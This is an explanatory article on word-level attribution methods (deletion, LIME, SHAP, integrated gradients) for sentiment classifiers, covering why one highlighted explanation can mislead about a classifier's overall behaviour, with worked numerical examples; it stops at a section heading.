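# Why the sentiment words highlighted in one explanation can mislead about how a text classifier behaves overall

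## What a word score in a single explanation means

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or praise and complaint. The most accurate classifiers are large neural networks, and nobody can tell from their millions of internal numbers why a given text landed in a given category. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one decision at a time. The most common kind gives every word in the text a positive or negative number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlights. Someone who sees "memorable" highlighted in a film review that the classifier judged positive learns something about that review. But even when the highlight is right, positive words may not push the classifier towards "positive" in general.

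### The classifier and the reviews

A sentiment classifier is a function *f* that takes a sentence *x* and outputs *f*(*x*), the probability that the sentence is positive. Much of the research uses SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. The dataset also includes sentiment scores for individual words, based on human judgements. "Memorable" has a score of 0.638, and words without sentiment have a score of zero.

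*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines what people can safely conclude from explanations of a movie-review classifier's predictions. The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained on SST-2, and it labelled 95.6% of sentences correctly. The data contain two easily confused scores for each word. The human sentiment score is the same wherever the word appears, while the word score is computed by an explanation method for one classifier's prediction on one sentence. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a human sentiment score of 0.028, which is practically neutral, but a word score of −0.82, close to the most extreme value possible on the scale used.

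RoBERTa is small and old by the standards of 2026, but the methods used to explain its outputs are still in use. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) treated two of the methods described below, LIME and SHAP, as the reference that their own faster method had to match. They worked with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, on sentiment, fake news and signs of depression. However, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's definitions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard word-level explanation of large language models that write free text as largely an open problem. This is partly because the same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a classifier that returns one probability.

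### Four ways to score a word

The simplest method is deletion, also called occlusion. A word's score is the probability the classifier gives for the whole sentence minus the probability it gives with that word removed or masked. For example, a classifier might give the review "A memorable but slow film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Word score |
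|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| memorable | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| but | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| film | 0.89 | +0.01 |

"Memorable" has a high positive score because removing it lowers the probability a lot, and "slow" has a negative score because removing it raises the probability. Each score only compares the classifier's output on two inputs, and the one with the word removed is often unnatural. Reviewers don't write "A but slow film", so a classifier that learned from real reviews may respond oddly to it. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the standard weaknesses of removal-based methods.

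Deletion scores also don't necessarily add up to the review's total effect on the prediction. Suppose the same classifier returns 0.50 when all five words are masked. The whole review then moved the prediction by 0.40, but the scores in the table total 0.34. The totals differ by 0.06 because a word's effect depends on which other words are present, and deletion tests each word only with all the others in place.

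Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes several words at once and does so thousands of times. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text:

1. It draws at random how many of the distinct words to remove, then which ones, and strips out every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times, all ten go.
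2. It runs the classifier on what is left and stores the probability.
3. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and gives each altered text a weight that depends only on the share of words removed. By their formula, a version of the five-word review with one word missing has a weight of about 0.91, and a version with four missing about 0.09.
4. It fits a linear model to the results: a constant, plus one coefficient for each word that is present. The coefficients are the word scores, and the user normally sees only the largest.

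A word's LIME score is its slope in a simple model that approximates the classifier on copies of one text with words removed. The score depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls as more words are removed, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose this setting. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score under a narrow setting and a positive score under the default one, with the same classifier and document.

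SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied that rule to predictions, with the words of a sentence in the role of the players. Start with every word masked and put the words back one at a time, noting how much the probability changes when "memorable" arrives. If "memorable" arrives last, the change is the deletion score, 0.35. If it arrives first, the change may be different: suppose the classifier returns 0.80 with only "memorable" visible, up from 0.50, a change of 0.30. The SHAP score is the average change over all possible orders, and five words have 120 of them. As a formula:

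$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *M* words in the sentence, *S* is any subset that leaves out word *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words of *S* come before word *i*. For a word in a five-word review, the sum has sixteen terms. Deletion uses only the term in which all the other words are present, which has a weight of one fifth in the SHAP average.

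The averaging restores the sum. In any single order the successive changes must add up to the distance between the fully masked sentence and the complete one, so their averages must do so too:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the prediction at the starting point. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and other authors call it completeness or efficiency. In the invented example the five SHAP scores would have to total exactly 0.40. They proved that only the Shapley formula combines the property with two further requirements. One is that an absent word scores zero. The other, consistency, concerns a change of classifier: if a word contributes at least as much to the new classifier as to the old one, whatever other words are present, its score must not fall. LIME with its usual weights does not satisfy all of this, although a different choice of weights makes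 the same regression return the SHAP scores.

Each additional word doubles the number of subsets, so the computation grows quickly. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features, so software approximates the scores. Zhou and colleagues used a variant called PartitionSHAP from the standard software library.

Integrated gradients, the fourth method, removes no words. It uses the fact that a neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and that one can change those numbers gradually. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It moves in a straight line from a neutral starting input *x′* to the real input *x*, and at each small step it measures how sensitive the output is to each number:

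$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word's score is the sum of the results over all the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a sum over some 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

Measuring sensitivity only at the sentence itself can miss an input's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), which climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to about 0.993 at *x* = 1. Its slope at the end point is only 0.034, so a method that looked only there would rate the input as nearly irrelevant. Integrating the slope over the whole path recovers the full 0.993. The small changes along the path add up to the total, so integrated gradients has the sum property for much the same reason as SHAP.

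### The baseline

All four methods compare the sentence with a version in which words are missing, so someone has to define "missing". The input with every word missing is called the baseline. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's starting value as the average prediction one would make knowing none of the input. Implementations for text commonly replace each absent word with a mask. For integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends an embedding of all zeros, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. No actual text corresponds to that input. The paper also advises developers to check that the network's score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions reflect the input and not a bias the network already had at the baseline.

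The choice of baseline can change a word's score. Sarpong and Commey use a function of two inputs, *x*₁ times *x*₂, at the point where both equal 1. This is like a classifier that responds only when two particular words occur together. Against a baseline with both words absent, each word gets a score of ½. Against a baseline with only the first word present, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Neither result is a mistake, because they compare the same prediction from the same classifier with different baselines.

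For this reason they write a word score as a quantity that depends on the classifier, the input and the baseline. In their survey they argue that no method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist of what a study should report, including the baseline. A well-known worry is that different methods often rank the words of one input differently. In their view, this disagreement is evidence about the classifier only if the methods share a baseline and the other settings, because otherwise the methods measure different quantities.

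### Reading the sign, the size and the colour

A positive score means that the word, in this sentence and relative to this baseline, moved the output towards the category being explained. If the software explains the probability of "negative" rather than "positive", every sign flips, and "memorable" gets a negative score. Colours may follow the same convention or a different one. In one illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, green marks symptoms that count towards a diagnosis of flu, and in another it marks words that favour "Christianity" over "Atheism".

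The size of a score is harder to interpret. In the deletion example, +0.35 means that removing the word lowers the probability by 35 percentage points. A SHAP score of 0.35 doesn't mean this, because it is an average over many partly masked sentences, and removing the word from the complete sentence might change the probability by more or less. Some software calculates scores for the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the probability *p*. A word that raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds, so the same word can look negligible or decisive depending on a setting the reader may never see.

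Zhou and colleagues report a rescaled SHAP score of 0.48 for "memorable" in one review. They divided all scores in the test set by a single factor, chosen so that the largest in magnitude became 1. The 0.48 therefore means a little under half of the most extreme score in the test set, and readers cannot convert it back into probability without knowing the factor. Using a single factor keeps scores comparable between sentences. A display that instead gives the strongest word in each sentence the darkest shade removes that comparability, so a word with a score of 0.03 in a sentence where no word matters much looks as dark as "memorable" with 0.35.

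A highlighted sentence usually doesn't show the baseline or how the scores were scaled. If the software displays only the largest scores, an unmarked word may still have had a small effect. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state whether they normalised, clipped, thresholded or recoloured their scores before display, and whether they kept the signs. They also warn against treating a score as a rate of change, as if one more unit of a feature would shift the prediction by the amount of its score. On that reading, a second "memorable" in a review would add as much as the first, which no standard method supports without strong further assumptions.

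The other sentences are missing from the picture too, and no better choice of colours would bring them in.

### One sentence, all sentences, and the reader

A local explanation covers one prediction on one input, while global behaviour is how the classifier responds across all the inputs people use it on. The deletion score of "memorable" came from running the classifier on the review with and without that word, so it doesn't show what the classifier would do with "A memorable disaster". LIME and SHAP run the classifier on far more texts, sometimes thousands, which can give a false impression of breadth because every text is a cut-down copy of the same review. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they noted that an explanation that matches the classifier near one input need not match it elsewhere, and that a feature that matters overall may not matter in a particular case, or the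 reverse.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the classifier did on that input, and plausible if it highlights the words a person would have picked. If a classifier has learned that exclamation marks go with praise, a faithful explanation would highlight the exclamation mark, and many readers would think the explanation was wrong. An explanation that highlighted "wonderful" instead would look sensible but misreport what the classifier did.

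Most research on the quality of explanations has concerned faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues argue that this covers only half of the problem, because people also have to understand the explanation correctly, and an explanation can be faithful without being understandable, or the reverse. For example, a complete trace of every calculation inside the network would be perfectly faithful but unusable, while a method that gave every word a score of zero would be trivial to understand but entirely false. Useful methods lie between these extremes, and readers still have to interpret their results.

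A reader can misinterpret an explanation even when its scores are correct. Zhou and colleagues open their argument with a review in which "memorable" has the highest score, 0.48, and "for" has −0.02. Even if both scores are exactly right, a reader may conclude that the classifier generally gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores words like "for". But the scores apply only to this review, and calculating them more accurately would not help to decide whether that conclusion is true.

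## From one highlighted word to a general rule

A reader who sees "memorable" highlighted in one review and concludes that the classifier relies on positive words has made several claims at once, and each can be true or false independently of the others. The table lists five, each with an invented result that would refute it. The scores are deletion scores, and the classifier labels a review "positive" whenever the probability of that label is above 0.5.

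| Claim | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| "Memorable" scores about the same in other reviews | In "Memorable only for its running time", "memorable" scores −0.20 |
| Other positive words score about the same as "memorable" | In "A charming but slow film", "charming" scores +0.03 |
| Negative words push equally hard the other way | In "A forgettable but slow film", "forgettable" scores −0.50, against +0.35 for "memorable" in the same position |
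| Words without a highlight, such as "but", don't matter | In "Great cast, but", the word "but" scores −0.40 |
| Changing the highlighted word would change the answer | "A memorable but slow film" still gets 0.55 without "memorable", so the answer stays "positive" |

The last row needs no new sentence, because the example used earlier already refutes that claim.

A single explanation provides very little evidence for most of these claims. It contains one observation of "memorable" and, if the review has no other strongly positive or negative words, no observations of how other such words score.

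Each result in the table refutes only the version of its claim that includes "always". Most readers probably mean "usually", and a single counterexample doesn't refute that. But a claim about what usually happens has to specify which words it covers, what scores it predicts and how often the prediction is correct. Zhou and colleagues restated the "memorable" claim as a prediction that words people rated as more positive than "memorable" have word scores between 0.48 and 1. On the review data, this was correct for only 3.1% of the words it covered.

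### Interpreting before generalising

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which people reason. A word score describes mathematically what the classifier did, for example that its prediction dropped by 32% when the embedding of "great" was set to zero. The reader interprets this informally as "'great' is important here". After reading a few more highlighted sentences, the reader combines these interpretations into a general one, perhaps that strongly emotional words are important to this classifier.

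Readers who turn scores into verbal labels lose much of the information before they form a general rule. Suppose "memorable" scores 0.35, 0.30 and 0.02 in three reviews. Someone who notes these as "important", "important" and "not very important" will probably conclude that the word is usually important. It would be more exact to say that the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.35 and that the third review needs a closer look.

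People also call a word "important" regardless of which method scored it, so two readers can seem to agree about a classifier when they have measured different things.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose collecting word scores from many sentences, making a general statement about the scores, checking how often it holds, and only then putting the result into ordinary words, including the exceptions. They call the numerical statement an explanation summary, hence the name ExSum.

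To measure accuracy, researchers count a classifier's right and wrong answers for each category over a whole test set, in a table called a confusion matrix. They can then say, for instance, that the classifier is right on 97.6% of positive reviews. One correct answer wouldn't show that it is good at recognising positive reviews, because random guessing would be right half the time. Zhou and colleagues knew of no equivalent of the confusion matrix for claims about word scores.

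Generalising the numbers first still requires a person to decide which words belong together and how wide a range of scores counts as similar. But these choices are now explicit, so other people can dispute them.

### Why people want a general rule

ExSum argues for its account of how people reason but doesn't test it on readers. In an MIT News article, *Unpacking black-box models*, Zewe (2022) reports the lead author's view that people who see positive words highlighted are likely to assume that all positive words contribute positively. ExSum supports this with three common uses of explanations, all of which require conclusions about more than one input.

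One use of explanations is to find spurious cues, which are features that occur with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Zhou and colleagues describe a collection of chest X-rays in which most of the COVID-19 cases came from one hospital, whose name appeared on the images as a watermark. A model could score well by detecting the watermark. The exclamation mark mentioned earlier would be such a cue in text. Saying that a model relies on the watermark is already a general claim about any image that has one.

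Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. The LIME explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" category. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The explanation was useful because it showed the researchers which words to investigate, but the evidence for a general fault comes mostly from the word count and the new test.

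Explanations can also be used to check fairness. If a loan model's decision on one applicant depends heavily on gender, that refutes the claim that gender never affects the model's decisions, but finding hardly any effect for one applicant proves very little about the next. Zhou and colleagues regard both observations as exploratory and want a whole population of cases before anyone calls the model fair or discriminatory. Zewe gives a text example in which a researcher could test whether male pronouns generally contribute positively and female pronouns negatively.

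People may also want to learn from a model that outperforms them. Suppose a model trained on CT scans, with labels from years of follow-up visits, detects early cancers that doctors miss. Doctors would study the highlighted regions to apply what they learned to new patients, and a scientific theory based on those regions would have to hold for patients in general.

Zhou and colleagues write that people rarely study an explanation for the sake of one specific input, which seems too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model, and a doctor deciding whether to act on one flu diagnosis mainly needs to trust the prediction.

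### When the inference is sound

One defense of local explanations is that they are meant to describe only the input being explained, so the mistake lies with the reader who generalizes from them. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves write that one explanation is not enough to judge a model as a whole.

The people who developed explanation methods have themselves encouraged readers to generalise from individual explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a handful of explained predictions as a way to understand the whole model. Their selection procedure, submodular pick, chooses texts whose explanations together include as many as possible of the words that matter across the collection. This gives the reader a more varied sample, but the reader still has to infer a rule from it informally.

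A stronger defence is that for some classifiers the inference is valid. Take a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and looks only at which words are present. If it is also additive, it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights:

$$s(x)=b+\sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if word *j* is in the review and 0 if not, *w*ⱼ is the word's weight, and *b* is a constant. A high total *s* means "positive". Removing word *j* changes one term of the sum and leaves all the others as they were, so the deletion score is

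$$s(x)-s(x\text{ without }j)=w_j$$

The rest of the review cancels out, so "memorable" gets the same score in every review that contains it, and one explanation is enough to find that score. SHAP gives the same score when the baseline has every word masked, because it averages this difference over all orders of adding the words, and the difference is always *w*ⱼ. If the baseline is the average review, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features gives *w*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ), where *p*ⱼ is the share of reviews containing the word. This score is smaller for common words, but it has the same sign as *w*ⱼ and is the same in every review with the word.

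Most classifiers, though, report a probability. Logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, calculates it by putting the total, *s*, through an S-shaped curve, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The curve always rises, so removing a word with a positive weight always lowers the probability. The sign of the word's effect therefore still carries over to every review, but the size doesn't. If "memorable" has a weight of 1 and the total is 0.5, removing it lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, a score of 0.24. In a glowing review with a total of 5, removing it only lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, a score of 0.01.

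### What LIME returns for a linear text model

Mardaoui and Garreau proved a related result for LIME. Their linear model doesn't use plain presence or absence. It uses TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the text at hand and rare in the collection as a whole. Word *j* has the value

$$t_j=\frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

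where *m*ⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and *N*ⱼ is the number that contain the word. The denominator scales the values so that their squares add up to 1. The model multiplies each *t*ⱼ by a coefficient *w*ⱼ and adds the results. The theorem is that LIME's score for the word is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,w_j\,t_j$$

The factor of 1.36 comes from the scaling. When LIME removes some words, the denominator shrinks and the values of the remaining words increase. Without this effect, the factor would be 1.

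The proof assumes that LIME draws very many altered texts, gives them all practically the same weight, and reports every word instead of selecting a few, and that no single word dominates the text. The formula's error is inversely proportional to the number of distinct words. The default software doesn't weight all altered texts equally, but when Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times on a text with 29 distinct words, the scores agreed very well with the formula.

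Since *t*ⱼ is never negative, a word's LIME score has the same sign as its coefficient in any text, apart from the error. The size of the score depends on the text and the collection. If all the distinct words in a text have equal TF-IDF values, each value is 0.2 for 25 words and 0.1 for 100, so the same word gets half the score in the longer text. In a collection of 999 reviews, *v*ⱼ is 5.6 for a word found in 9 reviews and 1.7 for a word found in 499. If both words occur once in a review and have the same coefficient, the rare word's LIME score is about 3.3 times as large.

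Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex models for later work. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses LIME and gradient explanations mathematically for a text classifier built on attention, the mechanism modern language models use to combine information from different words. It finds these explanations more insightful than the attention weights.

### Which claims hold for an additive classifier

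For an additive classifier, "memorable" shifts the prediction in the same direction in every review. The size of the shift is also constant if one measures it on the total *s*, but not if one measures it on the probability or uses LIME with TF-IDF.

The score of "memorable" reveals only one of the classifier's thousands of weights. It doesn't show how the classifier treats other positive words, or negative ones, because each word has its own weight. In the same classifier, "memorable" could have a weight of 1, "charming" 0.1 and "forgettable" −2.5.

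A word with a deletion score of exactly zero has no weight, so it doesn't matter in any review. But an unmarked word may have a nonzero score that was too small to make the list, which Ribeiro and colleagues limit to ten words in several of their experiments. Twenty unmarked words with a score of 0.02 each would together contribute 0.40, more than "memorable" did in the earlier example.

Removing "memorable" might not change the answer. If the total is 3 and "memorable" contributes 1, the total without it is 2, which is still positive. Replacing it with "forgettable" would lower the total to −0.5 and make the answer "negative". The original explanation can't show this because it has no score for "forgettable".

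### Without knowing that the classifier is simple

RoBERTa is not additive, and readers often don't know what kind of classifier they are dealing with. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a local explanation reveals in that situation. They start with all the functions the model might be, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less flexible, meaning less able to fit random labels.

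If the model is known to be linear, its prediction and its slopes at one input determine it completely. If it may also have tiny, steep ripples, those slopes are no longer informative, because a ripple may have produced them. SHAP scores are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Justifying a general conclusion therefore requires further knowledge, for example that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

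*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for methods with the sum property, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A positive score doesn't in general mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. The scores also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained. Even for simple functions of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time under the conditions of the paper's proof.

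These theorems allow for functions that training might never produce, so real models could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with trained neural networks and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a feature. However, they used tabular and image data, and Günther and colleagues limit their analysis to tabular data. Neither result shows how often a general rule about words would fail for a trained text classifier.

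## Why the same word scores differently in different sentences

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used LIME to explain two predictions by a sentiment classifier, an LSTM, which is a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. LIME gave the word "not" a positive score in a sentence containing "not bad", which the LSTM judged positive, but didn't in a sentence containing "not good". Each explanation matched the classifier's behaviour on text similar to its own sentence, but someone who had seen only the "not bad" explanation could easily have expected "not" to count as positive in the other sentence too.

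Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage because a LIME explanation does not show which other sentences it applies to. A statement about both words has clearer coverage. If a sentence resembles "This movie is not bad" and contains both "not" and "bad", the LSTM predicts "positive" at least 95% of the time. A set of words that fixes the prediction in this way is an anchor.

A small SHAP calculation shows how both LIME explanations can be correct even though they give the same word opposite scores.

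### Two words and four probabilities

Suppose a classifier returns these invented probabilities of "positive" for two short phrases, depending on which words are visible and which are masked:

| Visible words | "not bad" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only "not" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only "bad" or only "good" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With two words there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so each SHAP score is the average of two changes:

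| Word | Change if revealed first | Change if revealed second | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in "not bad" | −0.10 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| "bad" in "not bad" | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| "not" in "not good" | −0.10 | −0.75 | −0.425 |
| "good" in "not good" | +0.40 | −0.25 | +0.075 |

On its own, "not" lowers the probability by 0.10 in both phrases. Its scores differ because it also reverses the effect of the word next to it, and that word alone would raise the probability in one phrase and lower it in the other.

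Revealing "bad" lowers the probability by 0.40 if "not" is still masked and raises it by 0.40 if "not" is already visible. These changes cancel in the average, so "bad" scores exactly zero. A highlighted display would leave the word unmarked, and a reader might conclude that it has no effect on the classifier. The exact zero depends on the numbers chosen here, but the score would still be only +0.025 if the full phrase had a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.80.

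"Good" has a small positive SHAP score in "not good", yet adding it to "not" lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.15, so its deletion score is −0.25. Both scores are correct, despite their opposite signs, because SHAP also includes the effect of "good" when "not" is masked, where it raises the probability. Deletion measures only the effect of removing "good" from the complete phrase.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For two words *i* and *j*, it is

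$$I_{ij}=f(\{i,j\})-f(\{i\})-f(\{j\})+f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between the two words is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.80 for "not bad" and −0.65 for "not good". In a two-word text, a word's SHAP score is its effect when revealed first plus half the interaction, so "bad" in "not bad" scores −0.40 + 0.40 = 0.

Readers can't work out the interaction from the scores alone. Another classifier might return 0.50 with neither word visible, 0.80 with only "not", 0.50 with only "bad" and 0.80 with both. Its scores for "not bad" would also be +0.30 and 0, but this classifier ignores "bad" and treats "not" as praise. The two classifiers would produce identical highlights for this phrase but could respond very differently to "not good" or to "bad" alone.

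### Several words that do the same job

A score can also change when no word reverses another. Suppose that any one of "brilliant", "moving" and "superb" is enough to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and that a second or third such word adds nothing. The words are then redundant, and SHAP divides the total of 0.40 among them:

| Words of praise in the review | SHAP score of "brilliant" | Deletion score of "brilliant" |
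|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "brilliant", "moving" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "brilliant", "moving", "superb" | 0.13 | 0 |

In the review with all three words, every deletion score is zero because the two remaining words keep the probability at 0.90. Removing all three would lower it by 0.40. A reader who compared this explanation with that of the first review might think the classifier had stopped responding to "brilliant", when only the surrounding words differ.

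The prediction may also have little room left to rise. Take an additive classifier in which every positive word has a weight of 2, the total without any of them is 0, and the usual S-shaped curve turns the total into a probability:

| Positive words | Total | Probability | Gain from the last word | SHAP score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
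| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.166 |

This is saturation, which also shrank the score of "memorable" in the glowing review earlier. It can shrink the scores of negative words too. A word with a weight of −2 lowers the probability by only 0.016 if the total without it is 6, but by 0.46 if that total is 1.

Computing scores in log-odds helps to distinguish saturation from redundancy. In the additive classifier, each positive word scores 2 on that scale, however many there are. In the redundant case, the score for "brilliant" still falls, from 2.2 when it is alone to 0.73 when it is one of three. Interactions also depend on the scale. Two positive words in the additive classifier have an interaction of −0.28 in probability and zero in log-odds.

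*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) found a similar pattern among negative words in a trained model. When several negative adjectives described the same noun, their interactions were positive, so each additional adjective made the prediction less negative than its separate effect would suggest.

### How attention makes scores depend on other words

For one simple kind of network, there is a formula that shows where this dependence comes from. The sentiment classifier in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* has a single layer of attention. Each word has a "value", a list of numbers that depends on the word and its position, and the classifier takes a weighted average of the values. The weights are the attention weights, and over the whole input they add up to 1. The layer has several "heads", each of which computes its own weighted average. With one head, the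 LIME score of a word that occurs once is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W\left(\alpha_j v_j-\alpha_h v_h\right)$$

Here *v*ⱼ is the word's value, αⱼ is its attention weight, and *W* contains the weights of the final layer. The symbols with *h* refer to the token that replaces a removed word at the same position. With several heads, the score is this expression averaged over the heads.

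A word's attention weight is its strength divided by the total strength of all the words. Suppose "brilliant" has a strength of 21 in a review with 79 neutral words of strength 1. Its attention weight is 21/100 = 0.21. If two other words of strength 21 replace two of the neutral words, the total rises to 140 and the weight of "brilliant" falls to 0.15. If *W* times the value of "brilliant" is 2, and the stand-in token contributes nothing, the LIME score drops from 0.63 to 0.45, even though the strength and value of "brilliant" are unchanged.

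The formula also implies that in this simple network with one head, leaving the stand-in token aside, other words can shrink a word's score but can't reverse its sign, because attention weights are always positive. A reversal such as the one with "not" needs a more complex network, for example one with several heads that have opposing effects, or with several layers, in which a word's value already reflects its neighbours. The analysis assumes long texts without repeated words. It may not carry over directly to deeper models such as RoBERTa, because approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

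If a word's contribution equals that of the stand-in token, its score is close to zero, even when both contributions are large. The choice of stand-in is therefore another reason why a word that matters can fail to be highlighted.

### A positive score when the output is falling

Replacing SHAP's average with another one wouldn't guarantee a reliable sign. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every scoring method that has the sum property (completeness) and is linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

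The features in the theorem are quantities that can vary continuously, such as a patient's age or one of the numbers in a word's embedding. Someone looks at one feature's score to learn whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood the person is asking about. It normally does, since a typical baseline sets every feature to zero or uses the training data. Second, the set of models must be varied enough that, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, some model behaves that way there and follows straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

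Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the scores to classify a model as "rising" or "falling" can guarantee better results than a coin flip. Its chance of being right about the worst-case rising model and its chance of being right about the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin flip.

The proof constructs models that get the same score but behave in opposite ways. In a simple version with one feature, the input is 0, the baseline is −1, and the question is how the models behave between −0.5 and 0.5.

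- The rising model is *f*(*t*) = *t* everywhere.
- The falling model is *f*(*t*) = −*t* from −0.5 upwards, and *f*(*t*) = 3*t* + 2 below −0.5.

Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline. By completeness, the score is therefore 0 − (−1) = +1 for both, even though one model is rising at the input and the other is falling. Changing the slope of the outer line could produce any other score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the constructed function can be one term of a sum.

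This example contains no interaction, so its positive score has a different cause from the one in "not good". The score here comes from a stretch of the curve near the baseline where the output rises steeply, whereas the earlier one came from the masked version of the sentence, in which "good" raised the output.

For text, the theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients, which treats the embedding as continuous, and to questions such as whether a slightly stronger word would raise the output. It doesn't apply directly to a feature that records only whether a word is present, because that feature has just two values and no neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the theorem to hold for discrete features with more than a few values.

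A plain gradient, the slope of the output at the input itself, correctly describes how the output responds to small enough changes in the input, because it ignores the baseline. In the experiments, gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model on the inputs in question. To find out whether a feature has any effect within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount ε. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, and the range extends a distance δ, then *n* trials detect a real effect with a probability of at least

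$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never report an effect that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together: for ten features, they put it at roughly 20,000 trials for a little over 90%. Many questions about words are far cheaper. To learn whether "not good" would do better without "good", one runs the classifier once more.

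Another response is to change the scoring method to use values near the input. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) keep the Shapley average but fill in unknown features with random values centred on the input, instead of drawing them from the whole dataset as SHAP does. They then score each feature by how much knowing its true value reduces the output's variance. They report better results than with LIME and SHAP in tests on synthetic and real data.

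For sentiment, though, readers rely on seeing which way each word pushed the prediction, and their method would remove that information. In a linear model, a feature's score is minus the square of its weight, multiplied by the variance of the random values, so a positive and a negative word with equally large weights would get the same score.

### Scoring phrases and pairs

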